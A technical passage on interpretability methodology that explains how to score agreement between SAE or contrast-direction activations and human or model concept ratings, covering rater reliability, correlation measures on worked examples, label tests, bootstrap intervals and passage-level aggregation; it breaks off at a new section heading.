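$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With three raters the reliability in the example rises from 0.6 to 0.82, and the observed correlation rises from 0.62 to 0.72.

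Human ratings can be much less reliable than this. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of model judges for measuring AI in different occupations, repeatedly split its human raters into two random halves and compared the halves' average ratings for each occupation. The median correlation was 0.049, which implies a reliability of about 0.09 for all the raters together and would limit any judge's correlation with their averages to about 0.30. The audit treats that limit as a rough guide, partly because the halves also differed in which tasks they covered. Still, a correlation of 0.25 would be close to the best possible, though anyone who didn't know about the limit would probably see it as a failure.

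Rare concepts make the problem worse. To imitate careless raters, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) flips a percentage of correct yes-or-no labels. The table below shows how such flips affect the correlation, assuming a true correlation of 0.8 and a rater who correctly labels 99% of passages that contain the concept and 99% of those that don't.

| Share of passages with the concept | How often two such raters agree | Reliability | Observed correlation |
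|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The raters are equally careful in all three rows and agree equally often, but in the last row nearly all the agreement is on passages that obviously don't contain the concept. Percentage agreement is therefore a poor measure of rater quality, and a study of a rare concept should report the reliability or the correlation between raters instead.

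### How well models agree with people

Few studies compare people and models on rating whether a concept is present in a passage, but *The human-authorship halo* (2025) used a closely related task. Human and model coders read the reasons that people and models gave for their judgements of literary style, and marked which of several criteria each reason mentioned. The study measured agreement with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. For the three criteria on which the human coders agreed best, the models' consensus reached an F1 of 0.97 for word choice and sound, 0.90 for formal constraints and 0.86 for clarity and coherence. Deciding whether a criterion was present was harder than deciding whether the comment was favourable, on which coders nearly always agreed once they had agreed on presence.

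These results are good, but they cover the easiest criteria and use a strict human standard, which counted a criterion only if both human coders had marked it. A model would probably have the most trouble with borderline cases, on which people disagree.

In *C²R* (2026), a paper on training SAEs, three people and GPT-5-mini did the same task for 30 features, predicting whether text would activate each one. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about concept ratings. The model's answers matched the people's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the model's scores for the features and the people's was only 0.74. *C²R* treats both figures as confirmation that the model is a suitable substitute for people. However, the match rate is weaker evidence than it seems, for the reason in the table above, and with a correlation of 0.74 the model and people could still rank the features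 fairly differently.

Paulo and Belrose report somewhat better agreement on another related task. The rater sees five short passages, four of which activate a feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't, without a description of the feature. Paulo and Belrose did the human part themselves and got 64% right on average, compared with 20% for guessing. Across features, the human scores and those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a correlation of 0.83. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. So a strong model can agree with one person about as well as another person does, but noticeably less well with someone else.

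The choice of model also matters. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, had a correlation of only 0.52 with the human scores.

These studies suggest that a strong model's ratings are reasonable to use for clear concepts and for comparing averages over many features. The studies give weaker support for relying on a model's ratings of a single subtle concept when no person has checked those ratings.

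### Errors that raters share

The attenuation formula assumes that errors are random, but a model tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge the same items ten times each and found that the ten ratings were worth between one and two independent ones. The number of independent ratings that $N$ correlated ratings are worth is

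$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between repeated ratings of items with the same correct answer. For the model with the most repetitive errors, $\rho$ was 0.885. Ten ratings were then worth 1.12, and no number of further ratings could bring this above 1.13.

Using different models helps, but less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. In many of these cases, the panel wrongly chose the label "contradiction".

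High agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right. In simulations with ratings on a scale, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that biased model judges could produce many false positives even when they agreed closely with human raters. For most measures of agreement, this risk was highest when agreement was high.

A rater who adds one point to every score leaves the correlation unchanged, but errors triggered by the same words that activate the feature can inflate it. Suppose a model gives a high fear rating to "I'm afraid we're closed on Mondays", and the feature under test is also active on the word "afraid" regardless of its meaning. These shared errors raise the correlation, and dividing by $\sqrt{\rho}$ to correct for attenuation would inflate it further. Highlighting may cause the same problem by drawing the rater's attention to the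 words that activate the feature. Studies in which one Claude model rates text for the features of another also call for some caution, since the two may have learned similar associations.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* proposes having people rate a subset of the items and using their ratings to correct the model's. In its simulations, this gave almost as much statistical power as having people rate everything. For concept ratings, researchers can also use the subset to directly check the assumption behind the attenuation formula. They can subtract the human rating from the model's rating on each passage and see whether the difference rises with the feature's activation. If it does, the model's ratings make the feature appear to track the concept better than it does.

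## Computing the agreement between ratings and activations

Once every passage has a rating and an activation, the researcher reduces the two lists to a score. The many ways to do this can give very different scores for the same data, mostly because a typical feature is inactive on nearly all text.

### Five measures on ten passages

Here are ten invented passages with ratings from 0 to 3. The ranks are for a measure that uses only the order of the values.

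| Passage | Rating | Activation | Rank of rating | Rank of activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the pairs of values follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (c_i-\bar c)^2}}$$

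A passage adds to the numerator if its activation and rating are both above average or both below, and subtracts from it otherwise. Here the average activation is 1.45 and the average rating is 0.7. The numerator is 25.85 and the denominator is 27.93, so $r$ is about 0.93. The maximum value of $r$ is 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

Adding a constant to either list or multiplying it by a positive number leaves this correlation unchanged (*JoyFrontBench*, 2026). This is useful because ratings and activations have no common unit.

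The *Spearman correlation* is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Tied values share their average rank, so the six passages with a rating of 0 each get 3.5, the average of 1 to 6. The result is about 0.78. It is lower than the Pearson correlation mainly because of passages 6 and 7, where only one of the two measures, the rating or the activation, indicates that the concept is present. In both passages, a small error in activation becomes a large error in rank.

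*Cosine similarity* has the same form as the Pearson correlation but doesn't subtract the averages:

$$\cos(\mathbf a,\mathbf c) = \frac{\sum_i a_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2\,\sum_i c_i^2}}$$

The cosine similarity is 0.94 here, but it depends on where zero is on the activation scale. If every activation were 5 higher, it would fall to 0.83, and a useless description with a rating of 1 for every passage would score higher, at 0.92. This is a risk for contrast directions, whose activations have no natural zero.

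*F1* is the harmonic mean of specificity and sensitivity. If $n_a$ passages activate the feature, $n_c$ contain the concept and $n_{ac}$ do both, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,n_{ac}}{n_a + n_c}$$

If a rating of 1 or more counts as present and an activation above zero counts as active, the feature is active on four passages, the concept is present in four, and three passages meet both conditions, so F1 is 0.75. Raising both cut-offs to 2 increases F1 to 1. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) points out that when researchers choose the cut-off using the test labels, the F1 is an upper bound on what they could get with a cut-off fixed in advance.

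The *area under the precision-recall curve* avoids choosing an activation cut-off. The researcher lowers the cut-off one step at a time from the highest activation, works out the specificity $P_k$ and the sensitivity $R_k$ at each step, and adds up

$$\sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

Passages 10, 9 and 8 each raise the sensitivity by 0.25 while the specificity stays at 1. Passage 7 counts as active only when the cut-off reaches zero, where every passage counts as active and the specificity is 0.4. The area is therefore $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.85$.

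The area expected by chance is the share of passages that contain the concept, which is 0.4 here. If only one passage in a thousand contained the concept, the area expected by chance would be 0.001, and an area of 0.85 would be far more impressive. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* therefore treats such areas as comparable only within one test set.

### Ties, zeros and outliers

Small changes to the ten passages show what the two correlations are sensitive to.

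| Data | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| The ten passages | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Without passage 10 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Passage 10 has an activation of 90 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| One extra passage with rating 0 and activation 9 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 990 extra passages with rating 0 and activation 0 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| The same 1,000 passages, with tiny random activations in place of the zeros | 0.94 | 0.08 |

Passage 10 supplies two thirds of Pearson's numerator, so the result depends heavily on it. If its activation were 90, the feature would presumably be no worse at recognising the concept, but Pearson would fall to 0.79 because the points would no longer be close to a line. Taking the logarithm of 1 plus the activation reduces this effect. (The researcher should decide to do so before seeing the scores.)

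A single strong false positive lowers the agreement much more. The extra passage in the fourth row could be like the combustion-engine patent that strongly activated the direction for "desperate".

Adding 990 passages where the rating and activation are both zero barely changes Pearson. With so many zeros, the averages are close to zero, so Pearson approaches the cosine similarity of 0.94. Spearman approaches 0.75, its value if both lists contained only yes-or-no values, because all the non-zero values have ranks near 1,000 and the differences between them hardly matter. For a rare SAE feature, Spearman therefore mostly measures whether the feature and the concept occur in the same passages, and how strongly they occur has little effect.

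The last row is closer to a contrast direction, which is almost never exactly zero. Noise now puts the silent passages in a random order from 1 to 996, and the ratings, which are nearly all 0, can't match it. Even a perfect feature does badly in this situation. If a concept is present in a share $\gamma$ of passages, the ratings are yes-or-no, and every passage with the concept has a higher activation than every passage without it, the Spearman correlation is only

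$$\sqrt{3\gamma(1-\gamma)}$$

For a concept in 0.1% of passages that is 0.055.

Spearman also depends on how the software handles ties. Some software breaks ties by position in the list instead of averaging the ranks. This would put the five irrelevant passages in the same order in both lists, which would count as agreement between the ratings and the activations, and Spearman for the ten passages would be 0.99.

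If every rating is the same, neither correlation is defined, because the denominator is zero. This often happens with small random samples and rare concepts, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out in their crowd-sourcing study. Bricken and colleagues had Claude predict activations and recorded a correlation of zero when it predicted the same value, usually 0, for every token. Leaving such features out instead can change an average a lot. If 20 of 100 features have undefined correlations and the rest average 0.50, the average is 0.40 under the first rule and 0.50 under the second. Researchers should report which rule they used and how often it applied.

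### Correlations with scores from a program

Some of the clearest correlations for individual features come from the 2023 study of a small model. Bricken and colleagues compared the activations of four features with scores from simple programs, which stood in for a rater. They admit that they picked features that were easy to analyse this way.

For a string $s$ of text, each program estimates

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}$$

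which is high if the string is much more likely in the proposed context than in the data as a whole. $P(s)$ is the product of the overall frequencies of the string's tokens. The base64 program gives each of the 64 permitted characters a probability of 1/64 and every other character a probability of $10^{-10}$. The DNA program does the same with the letters A, T, C and G, at 1/4 each. The programs for Arabic and Hebrew script check which block of the Unicode character table each character comes from. Since an activation can depend on earlier tokens, each program tries several starting points for the string and keeps the highest score.

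The researchers also looked for the most similar feature in a second model, trained on the same data from a different random starting point.

| Feature | Correlation with the program's score | Correlation with the similar feature in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The correlation for the Arabic feature comes from 40 million tokens. Arabic script makes up 81% of the feature's active tokens and 98% of those with activations above 5, compared with 0.13% of all tokens. A feature could match these shares and still miss most Arabic text, but its correlation would then be much lower, because the correlation also counts the tokens it misses.

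The other two correlations are so low because the programs identify their concepts imperfectly. The base64 program is too broad, since it also gives high scores to hexadecimal strings. The DNA program is too narrow. It misses sequences with a space in them, such as "TGG AGT", and the researchers report that in all but two of the disagreements they displayed, the feature was active on DNA that the program had missed. The correlation of 0.80 therefore probably understates how well that feature matches its description.

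The Hebrew result seems to have two causes. The feature is often strongly active on spaces and punctuation inside Hebrew text, which the program counts as non-Hebrew because other scripts use them too. The model also splits many Hebrew characters into two tokens, and a different feature is active on the first of these. This second cause is a real gap in the main feature's sensitivity, which a better program would not remove.

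The last column of the table is evidence that the problem is in the base64 program, because a feature that was mostly noise would be unlikely to have a correlation of 0.85 with a feature in a separately trained model. The correlation doesn't prove that "base64" is the right description, since both features could respond to something else that the two models have in common.

These programs at least make consistent errors that anyone can find by reading the code. When a person or a model rates a vaguer concept, the cause of a low correlation is much harder to find.

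### Testing the measures themselves

With so many measures available, researchers need some way of choosing between them. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly all published tests of descriptions do the same thing. Each takes a list of activations and a list of concept labels and computes a score from them. The tests differ in four respects:

- the measure of agreement
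- the source of the labels, such as people, a model or an existing labelled dataset
- the size of the samples, such as single tokens or whole passages
- the dataset

They fitted 19 earlier studies into this framework and compared 18 measures using two simple tests. Both start with the correct labels for a unit. The *missing-labels test* deletes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates too narrow a description. The *extra-labels test* adds positive labels at random until there are about twice as many, which imitates too broad a description. In both cases, a good measure should give the altered labels a lower score.

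The researchers put every measure on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted a drop of more than 0.001 as a success. To pass, a measure had to succeed for more than 90% of units in both tests. They ran the tests on real units from image models and GPT-2, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. The simulated units ranged from active on half of the inputs to active on one in 10,000.

They also tested whether each measure could pick out the correct description of a unit whose function is known, such as a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 that predicts one particular token. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate description and checked whether the correct pairs ranked highest. They summarised the results as the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, and averaged it over ten settings.

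| Measure | Success with missing labels (real units) | Success with extra labels (real units) | Picking correct descriptions | Result of the label tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.877 | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.867 | pass |
| Area under precision-recall curve, labels predict activity | 96% | 99% | 0.841 | pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.814 | pass |
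| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | 0.814 | pass |
| Area under precision-recall curve, activations predict concept | 99% | 96% | 0.690 | borderline |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | 96% | 59% | 0.800 | borderline |
| Specificity | 99% | 0% | 0.672 | fail |
| Sensitivity | 46% | 100% | 0.804 | fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.722 | fail |
| Balanced accuracy, labels predict activity | 99% | 54% | 0.798 | fail |
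| Balanced accuracy, activity predicts concept | 64% | 100% | 0.809 | fail |
| AUC, labels predict activity | 95% | 59% | 0.765 | fail |
| AUC, activations predict concept | 53% | 100% | 0.757 | fail |
| Difference in average activation | 60% | 99% | 0.695 | fail |
| Pearson, top-and-random sampling | 88% | 60% | 0.661 | fail |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | 0.085 | fail |
| Spearman, top-and-random sampling | 80% | 60% | 0.342 | fail |

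*Intersection over union* is the number of samples with both the concept and an active feature, divided by the number with at least one of them. It always ranks descriptions in the same order as F1. *AUC* is the probability that a random positive sample scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative samples. *Weighted pointwise mutual information* is higher for labels that fit the active samples but are rare elsewhere. The *difference in average activation* compares samples that contain the concept with samples that don't.

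Most of the failures happen because the concepts are rare. In the chess example, the description "sports and games" covers ten times as many passages as the feature responds to. It still has an accuracy of 98.2%, because nearly all passages are about something else and don't activate the feature. Its AUC is 0.99 when the labels are used to predict activity. The Pearson correlation (0.31) and F1 (0.18) reflect much better how poor the description is.

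Pearson correlation's success depends on uniform sampling. With top-and-random sampling, it detected the extra labels in the simulations 23% of the time for units active on 1% of inputs, and only 3% of the time for units active on 0.1%. Importance weighting can correct for this if the sample contains enough of the relevant text. Oikarinen and colleagues think this problem explains a 2023 finding that neuron descriptions with very high top-and-random scores could have fairly low F1 scores.

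Cosine similarity did nearly as well as Pearson, but the researchers advise against it because it depends on the zero point. When they added 1 to every activation of one set of units, cosine similarity's score for picking correct descriptions fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while every other measure's score stayed the same.

### Is Spearman really that bad?

Spearman correlation failed both label tests. At picking correct descriptions, it had an area under the curve of only 0.085, against 0.877 for Pearson correlation. The gap was larger on the GPT-2 neurons, with 0.014 for Spearman and at least 0.99 for Pearson.

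Some of this probably comes from the treatment of ties. The simulated units had only yes-or-no activations and labels. Spearman with averaged ranks is identical to Pearson on such data, so it should have passed the same tests that Pearson did. The reported results differ, so the calculation must have handled ties differently.

The real units are stronger evidence. The last-layer neurons' activations are almost never exactly zero, so their maximum score for a rare concept is low even with averaged ranks. The maximum is higher for common concepts, so a poor description that covers a lot of text can outscore the correct description of a rare concept.

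None of the units in these experiments were SAE features, which differ in that so many of their activations are exactly zero. Bricken and colleagues used Spearman for their automated scoring of SAE features and found almost the same distribution of scores with Pearson. But they drew half of their examples from across the features' activation ranges, so there were far fewer zeros than in a random sample. Spearman with averaged ranks seems acceptable as a supplement to Pearson for SAE features, but it is close to useless for contrast directions on random text.

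The 2025 results have other limits. The missing-labels and extra-labels tests used only correct yes-or-no labels, so they did not test how well the measures work with graded ratings or rater error. In three of the ten settings for picking correct descriptions, the labels came from a model that matches images to text, and there the area under the precision-recall curve (with labels predicting activity) did slightly better than Pearson. The language tests used single tokens as concepts, which are much simpler than "brain sciences". The researchers say that passing the label tests does not prove that a measure is good, and that their units of known function may differ from units deeper inside a model. Still, the rare-concept explanation for the failures is mathematical and should apply to any kind of unit, so the failures are more informative than the exact ranking of the measures that passed.

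### Two opposite meanings of "recall"

Studies name these measures differently, so comparing their results requires checking the definitions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* uses "recall" for specificity (the share of active samples that contain the concept) and "precision" for sensitivity. The two names are swapped when the feature is treated as a detector of the concept.

The reversal comes from choosing either the activations or the concept as the ground truth. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the activations as the ground truth and the description as a prediction of them, so a sample that activates the feature but lacks the concept is a miss. For somebody who wants to use the feature as a detector, the concept is the ground truth and the same sample is a false alarm. The researchers acknowledge that their choice is arbitrary and that other studies make the opposite one.

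Pearson, Spearman, cosine similarity, F1 and intersection over union are the same whether the labels predict the feature's activity or the activity predicts the labels, but AUC, balanced accuracy and the area under the precision-recall curve differ. For "sports and games", AUC is 0.99 when the labels predict the activity and 0.55 when the activity predicts the labels. The precision-recall area of 0.85 for the ten passages uses the activity to predict the labels, which is the version that was borderline in the tests. That version failed only for simulated units active on about half of all inputs, which is rarely a concern with SAE features.

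### Confidence intervals

A correlation from a sample is an estimate, and it needs a range around it. The textbook method converts $r$ to

$$z = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. One adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts the two ends back. For the ten passages this gives a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.98.

However, the method assumes that both lists roughly follow a bell curve, and lists of mostly zeros don't. In the earlier example of 10,000 samples, 120 had both the concept and an active feature, 30 had only an active feature, 80 had only the concept and 9,770 had neither. If we treat the ratings and activations as yes-or-no values, their correlation is 0.69, and the textbook interval is 0.68 to 0.70. Allowing for chance variation in the counts of 120, 30 and 80 gives an interval of about 0.63 to 0.74, which is five times as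 wide. The textbook interval is narrower because it gives the 9,770 empty samples as much weight as the rest, although they add almost no information.

A better general method is the *bootstrap*. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the rated passages, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the correlation. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. If several passages come from the same document, the researcher should draw whole documents, because such passages tend to resemble each other. This matters for a concept like Arabic script, which usually appears in long stretches. If the sample is weighted, the researcher has to use the weights in every recalculation.

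The bootstrap can't make up for a lack of positive cases. If the ten passages were resampled, about 35% of the new samples would leave out passage 10, which supplies most of the correlation. To compare two descriptions of one feature, it's best to compute both correlations on each new sample and take the difference, since much of the chance variation affects both.

### Reading a correlation

A correlation of 0.74 does not mean that the feature is right 74% of the time. For yes-or-no lists and a rare concept, there is a simple approximation:

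$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{specificity} \times \text{sensitivity}}$$

Neither factor can exceed 1, so both must be at least $r^2$. A correlation of 0.74 would then guarantee a specificity and a sensitivity of at least 55%, while 0.38 would guarantee only 14%. Given the Arabic feature's specificity of 81%, a correlation of 0.74 would put its sensitivity at about 68%. This estimate is rough because the actual calculation used the strength of the activations.

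By the same formula, a perfect feature gets a correlation of about 0.71 if its description covers only half of the text it responds to, and also if the description covers all of that text plus an equal amount of other text. The correlation alone doesn't indicate whether to broaden or narrow the description, so a study should also report specificity and sensitivity.

There is also no fixed correlation that counts as good. Unreliable ratings lower the maximum possible correlation, and the choice of text can raise or lower the measured one. We can reasonably compare two descriptions using the same passages and rating method, but a feature with a correlation of 0.6 in one study isn't necessarily worse than a feature with 0.8 in another.

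A high correlation over a whole corpus doesn't show that a feature activates more strongly when its concept is expressed more strongly. Suppose a rare feature is active on exactly the passages that contain its concept. Among these passages, ratings of 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, activations are spread evenly between zero and the maximum, and the two are unrelated. The Pearson correlation over the whole corpus would still be about 0.80, only because these passages differ from those where the feature is inactive.

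To test the relationship with strength, the researcher must recompute the correlation using only the passages that contain the concept and activate the feature. For the invented feature, it would be zero. Only three of the ten passages remain, and their correlation is 0.99, but three passages are far too few to rely on.

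## Rating whole passages for topics, emotions and character traits

Raters score whole passages for topics, emotions and character traits because these are expressed over longer stretches of text. A rater can decide whether a single token is Arabic script, but can't sensibly rate the word "the" for fear. The feature still has one activation per token, so the researcher has to combine these into one value per passage. Different ways of combining them can rank the same passages in opposite orders.

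### Maximum, mean and last token

Suppose a feature for fear has the following activations on two short sentences, each with eight tokens including the full stop.

| Sentence | Activations | Maximum | Mean | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no fear of frost tonight. | 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| He held his breath as footsteps approached. | 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

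The first sentence ranks higher by maximum and the second by mean. Most raters would find more fear in the second, so the mean agrees better with them here. The maximum does better when a concept appears briefly but is important. If a long letter contains one threatening sentence, the mean activation of a feature for threats will be close to zero, but a rater asked whether the letter contains a threat will say yes.

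Researchers should combine token activations in a way that matches the rating question. The maximum suits questions about whether a concept appears anywhere in the passage, and the mean suits questions about how much of the passage expresses it. Researchers should choose the question and the method before they see any scores, because otherwise they could try several combinations and report the one where ratings and activations agree best.

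Taking the mean also requires deciding which tokens to include. A language model processes each token using only the text up to that point, so activations on the first line of a story can't reflect a fright that comes later. A rater scores the story after reading all of it. Sofroniew and colleagues skipped the start of each story when they built their emotion vectors, because the emotion might not be apparent yet. The vectors' activity still varied within the stories, and was generally highest on the parts that expressed the emotion or allowed a reader to infer it.

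Only the last token's activation can reflect the whole passage, but the model's internal state at that token also helps to predict what comes next, which may involve a different emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with eight messages for which they expected the reply's emotion to differ from the user's. They compared the emotion vectors' activations at the punctuation mark that ended the message with those at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The correlation was only 0.11.

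They then had the model write 20 tokens of each reply. The average activations over these replies correlated at 0.87 with the activations at the colon and at 0.59 with those at the punctuation mark. Both tokens come at the end of the user's message, so a researcher could reasonably choose either as the "last token", but activations at the colon predict the emotion of the reply much better.

### The effect of passage length

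A longer passage gives a feature more chances to be active by accident, which raises its maximum activation. Suppose a feature has a 0.1% chance of being active on any irrelevant token, independently of the other tokens. It then has a 12% chance of being active somewhere in a passage of 128 tokens and an 87% chance in a passage of 2,048 tokens. Real activations tend to cluster, so the increase would be slower in practice.

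Contrast directions have the same problem. If a direction's activations on irrelevant text vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the maximum averages about 2.5 in a 100-token passage and 3.2 in a 1,000-token passage.

Extra text can dilute a passage's mean activation. If the sentence about footsteps continued with 24 tokens about the wallpaper that didn't activate the feature, its mean would fall from 3 to 0.75. This is lower than the frost sentence's mean of 1, even though the man is just as frightened. Short passages also have noisier means, so they tend to fill both the top and the bottom of a ranking.

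Differences in passage length can make ratings and activations agree when they are otherwise unrelated. Longer passages have more room for a concept to appear, so they may get both higher ratings and higher maximum activations. If ratings and maximum activations each correlate at 0.5 with length and have no other connection, they correlate at 0.25 with each other. The simplest solution is to use passages of equal length.

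But cutting documents into equal pieces can leave the rater with less information than the model. In one template from Sofroniew and colleagues, a user says that a ten-year marriage has been going either really well or really badly, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, the "happy" vector's activation still differed slightly between the two versions during the party description. A rater who saw only that description would have to give both versions the same score. Researchers can avoid this mismatch by running the model on the short passage alone or by showing the rater the earlier text too.

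### Averaging before or after the SAE

With an SAE, the researcher can also average the model's internal state over the passage first, and then compute a single activation from the average. This is not the same as averaging the activations. Suppose the weighted sum plus offset for a feature is 4 on one token and −3, −3 and −2 on three others. The activations are 4, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1. The average of the four original numbers is −1, so the feature is silent if the averaging comes first:

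$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i+b)\ \ \ge\ \ \max\!\Big(0,\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_i+b\Big)$$

Averaging first never gives the larger value, and it tends to remove features active on only a few tokens. The order doesn't matter for a contrast direction, because a projection doesn't turn negative values into zeros.

Wang and colleagues trained SAEs directly on internal states averaged over stretches of 32 to 512 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They then looked at ten passages that strongly activated each of 1,000 randomly chosen features. A feature passed their test if at least six of its passages shared a stable meaning or function that a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could not explain. Of these features, 34.8% passed, compared with 17.2% for a standard SAE trained on single tokens.

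They also tested how well features could detect backtracking, which means dropping one plan and trying another partway through a piece of reasoning. The word "wait" often signals backtracking, but it also appears in sentences like "Please wait by the entrance". After the researchers removed such cues, their SAE trained on averages still detected 66% of the backtracking, while two SAEs trained on single tokens detected less than 5%.

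These results suggest that passage-level training helps with abstract concepts. They don't show that averaging would improve the features of an existing token-level SAE, because the new SAEs learned different features.

### SAE features as labels for documents

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers ran documents through Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and recorded each SAE feature's highest activation in each document, which gave a list of 65,536 numbers per document. For many purposes they kept only whether each number was above zero, so one active token was enough to label the whole document with a feature's description.

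They used these labels to look for unexpected connections between concepts in 5,000 internet comments from the CivilComments dataset and 5,000 documents from the Pile. They selected pairs of features that often occurred in the same documents but had dissimilar descriptions. A model wrote new descriptions for both features in each pair and judged whether each description fitted each of 1,000 texts from the same dataset. According to these judgements, the pairs found with the SAE generally occurred together more strongly than pairs proposed by a language model or by an older statistical method for finding topics.

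This check compares the ratings for one feature with the ratings for another, so it doesn't test whether ratings agree with activations. Suppose two features are both active only on documents 1 to 50 of 100, while the judge finds both concepts only in documents 51 to 100. Both methods would show the pair always occurring together, even though the activations and ratings disagree on every document.

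The paper measures agreement directly in an appendix, but on different texts. It uses 1,000 documents from the Pile, 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and 1,000 answers that GPT-5 gave to users' questions, and does not include CivilComments. The researchers randomly picked 100 features from those active on more than 10% of the texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each text had the property in each feature's description, and the researchers computed F1 between these judgements and the feature's activity.

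They did this once with descriptions written from ten active and ten inactive documents in the same collection, and once with existing descriptions based on chatbot conversations. They also compared the 70B model's SAE with an 8B model's. With the new descriptions, the larger model's features had a clearly higher median F1 on the GPT-5 answers, which resemble the conversations used to train the SAEs, but there was little difference on the abstracts and the Pile. With the existing descriptions, the larger model's scores were similar across all three collections.

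The paper presents the F1 scores only as plots of their distributions. They would be hard to interpret without a baseline anyway, because common features can get a fair F1 by chance. If a feature is active on a share $p$ of the texts, the judge finds the concept in a share $q$, and the two are unrelated, then F1 is about

$$\frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

This is 0.1 if both shares are 10%, and 0.6 if both are 60%. The study also provides no evidence about the rare features that make up much of an SAE, since it left out features active on 10% or fewer of the texts.

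Another experiment shows that an apparent error can come from a text's label. The researchers had a model produce answers in 13 different tones, then looked for features that were active more often on these than on ordinary answers. GPT-5 compared the features' descriptions with the name of the tone, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related meaning and 0 for an unrelated one. The average was 0.80. One feature for the "organized" tone was described as "Q/A transition points in educational content" and scored only 0.5. But the instructions for this tone were to structure answers as a list of frequently asked questions, so the feature's description fitted the texts well, and better than the word "organized" did.

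A retrieval test in the same paper uses the strength of activations as well as their presence. The researchers wrote 30 to 50 queries about properties such as tone or reasoning style for each of six collections of 10,000 texts. They ranked the texts by a weighted sum of the activations of features with relevant descriptions, and a model judged whether each query applied to each text. The SAE ranking generally matched or beat the alternatives, and it did best on chatbot answers, reasoning transcripts and the Pile. This is good evidence that groups of features can track abstract properties of a text, but a group can succeed even if some of its features are poorly described.

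### How the emotion study used existing text

Sofroniew and colleagues relied much less on ratings. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on text from four existing sources: Common Corpus, parts of the Pile, LMSYS-Chat-1M (a dataset of a million real chatbot conversations), and a dataset of conversations between humans and assistants. They computed each emotion vector's activations on this text and displayed the snippets that activated it most strongly. In these snippets, they highlighted tokens with activations above the 90th percentile.

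They report that the vectors activated strongly on text that illustrated the right emotion. In the main text, they name no rater or rubric for this check and report no correlation between emotion ratings and activations on natural text. The result therefore concerns each vector's strongest examples. It doesn't show how often a vector misses its emotion or whether moderate activations go with moderate emotion.

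The paper's other checks use different kinds of text.

| Text | Natural text? | Activation used | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents from the four existing sources | Yes | Each token | Inspection of the snippets with the strongest activations |
| Stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | Each token | Inspection of where in the stories the vectors were active |
| 12 prompts that suggest an emotion without naming it | No | Colon before the reply | Comparison with the intended emotion |
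| Templates in which only a number changes | No | Colon before the reply | Comparison with the expected rise or fall |
| Over 6,000 transcripts of model evaluations | No | Mean over the assistant's tokens | Inspection of the 50 highest-ranking transcripts for each vector |

The researchers read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that each story showed the right emotion. This check covered the text used to build the vectors and involved no activations.

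The paper also contains several correlations that could be mistaken for agreement with ratings of text. Two of them, 0.81 and 0.66, compare the main ways in which the vectors differ from one another with human ratings of how pleasant and how intense 45 emotions are. The people in that study rated the emotions themselves, not passages. Another, 0.71, is between the "blissful" vector's activation on descriptions of activities and how strongly the model preferred those activities, but no one rated how blissful the descriptions were.

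A direct test would only require ratings of random passages from the same four sources.

### Character traits in elicited answers and real conversations

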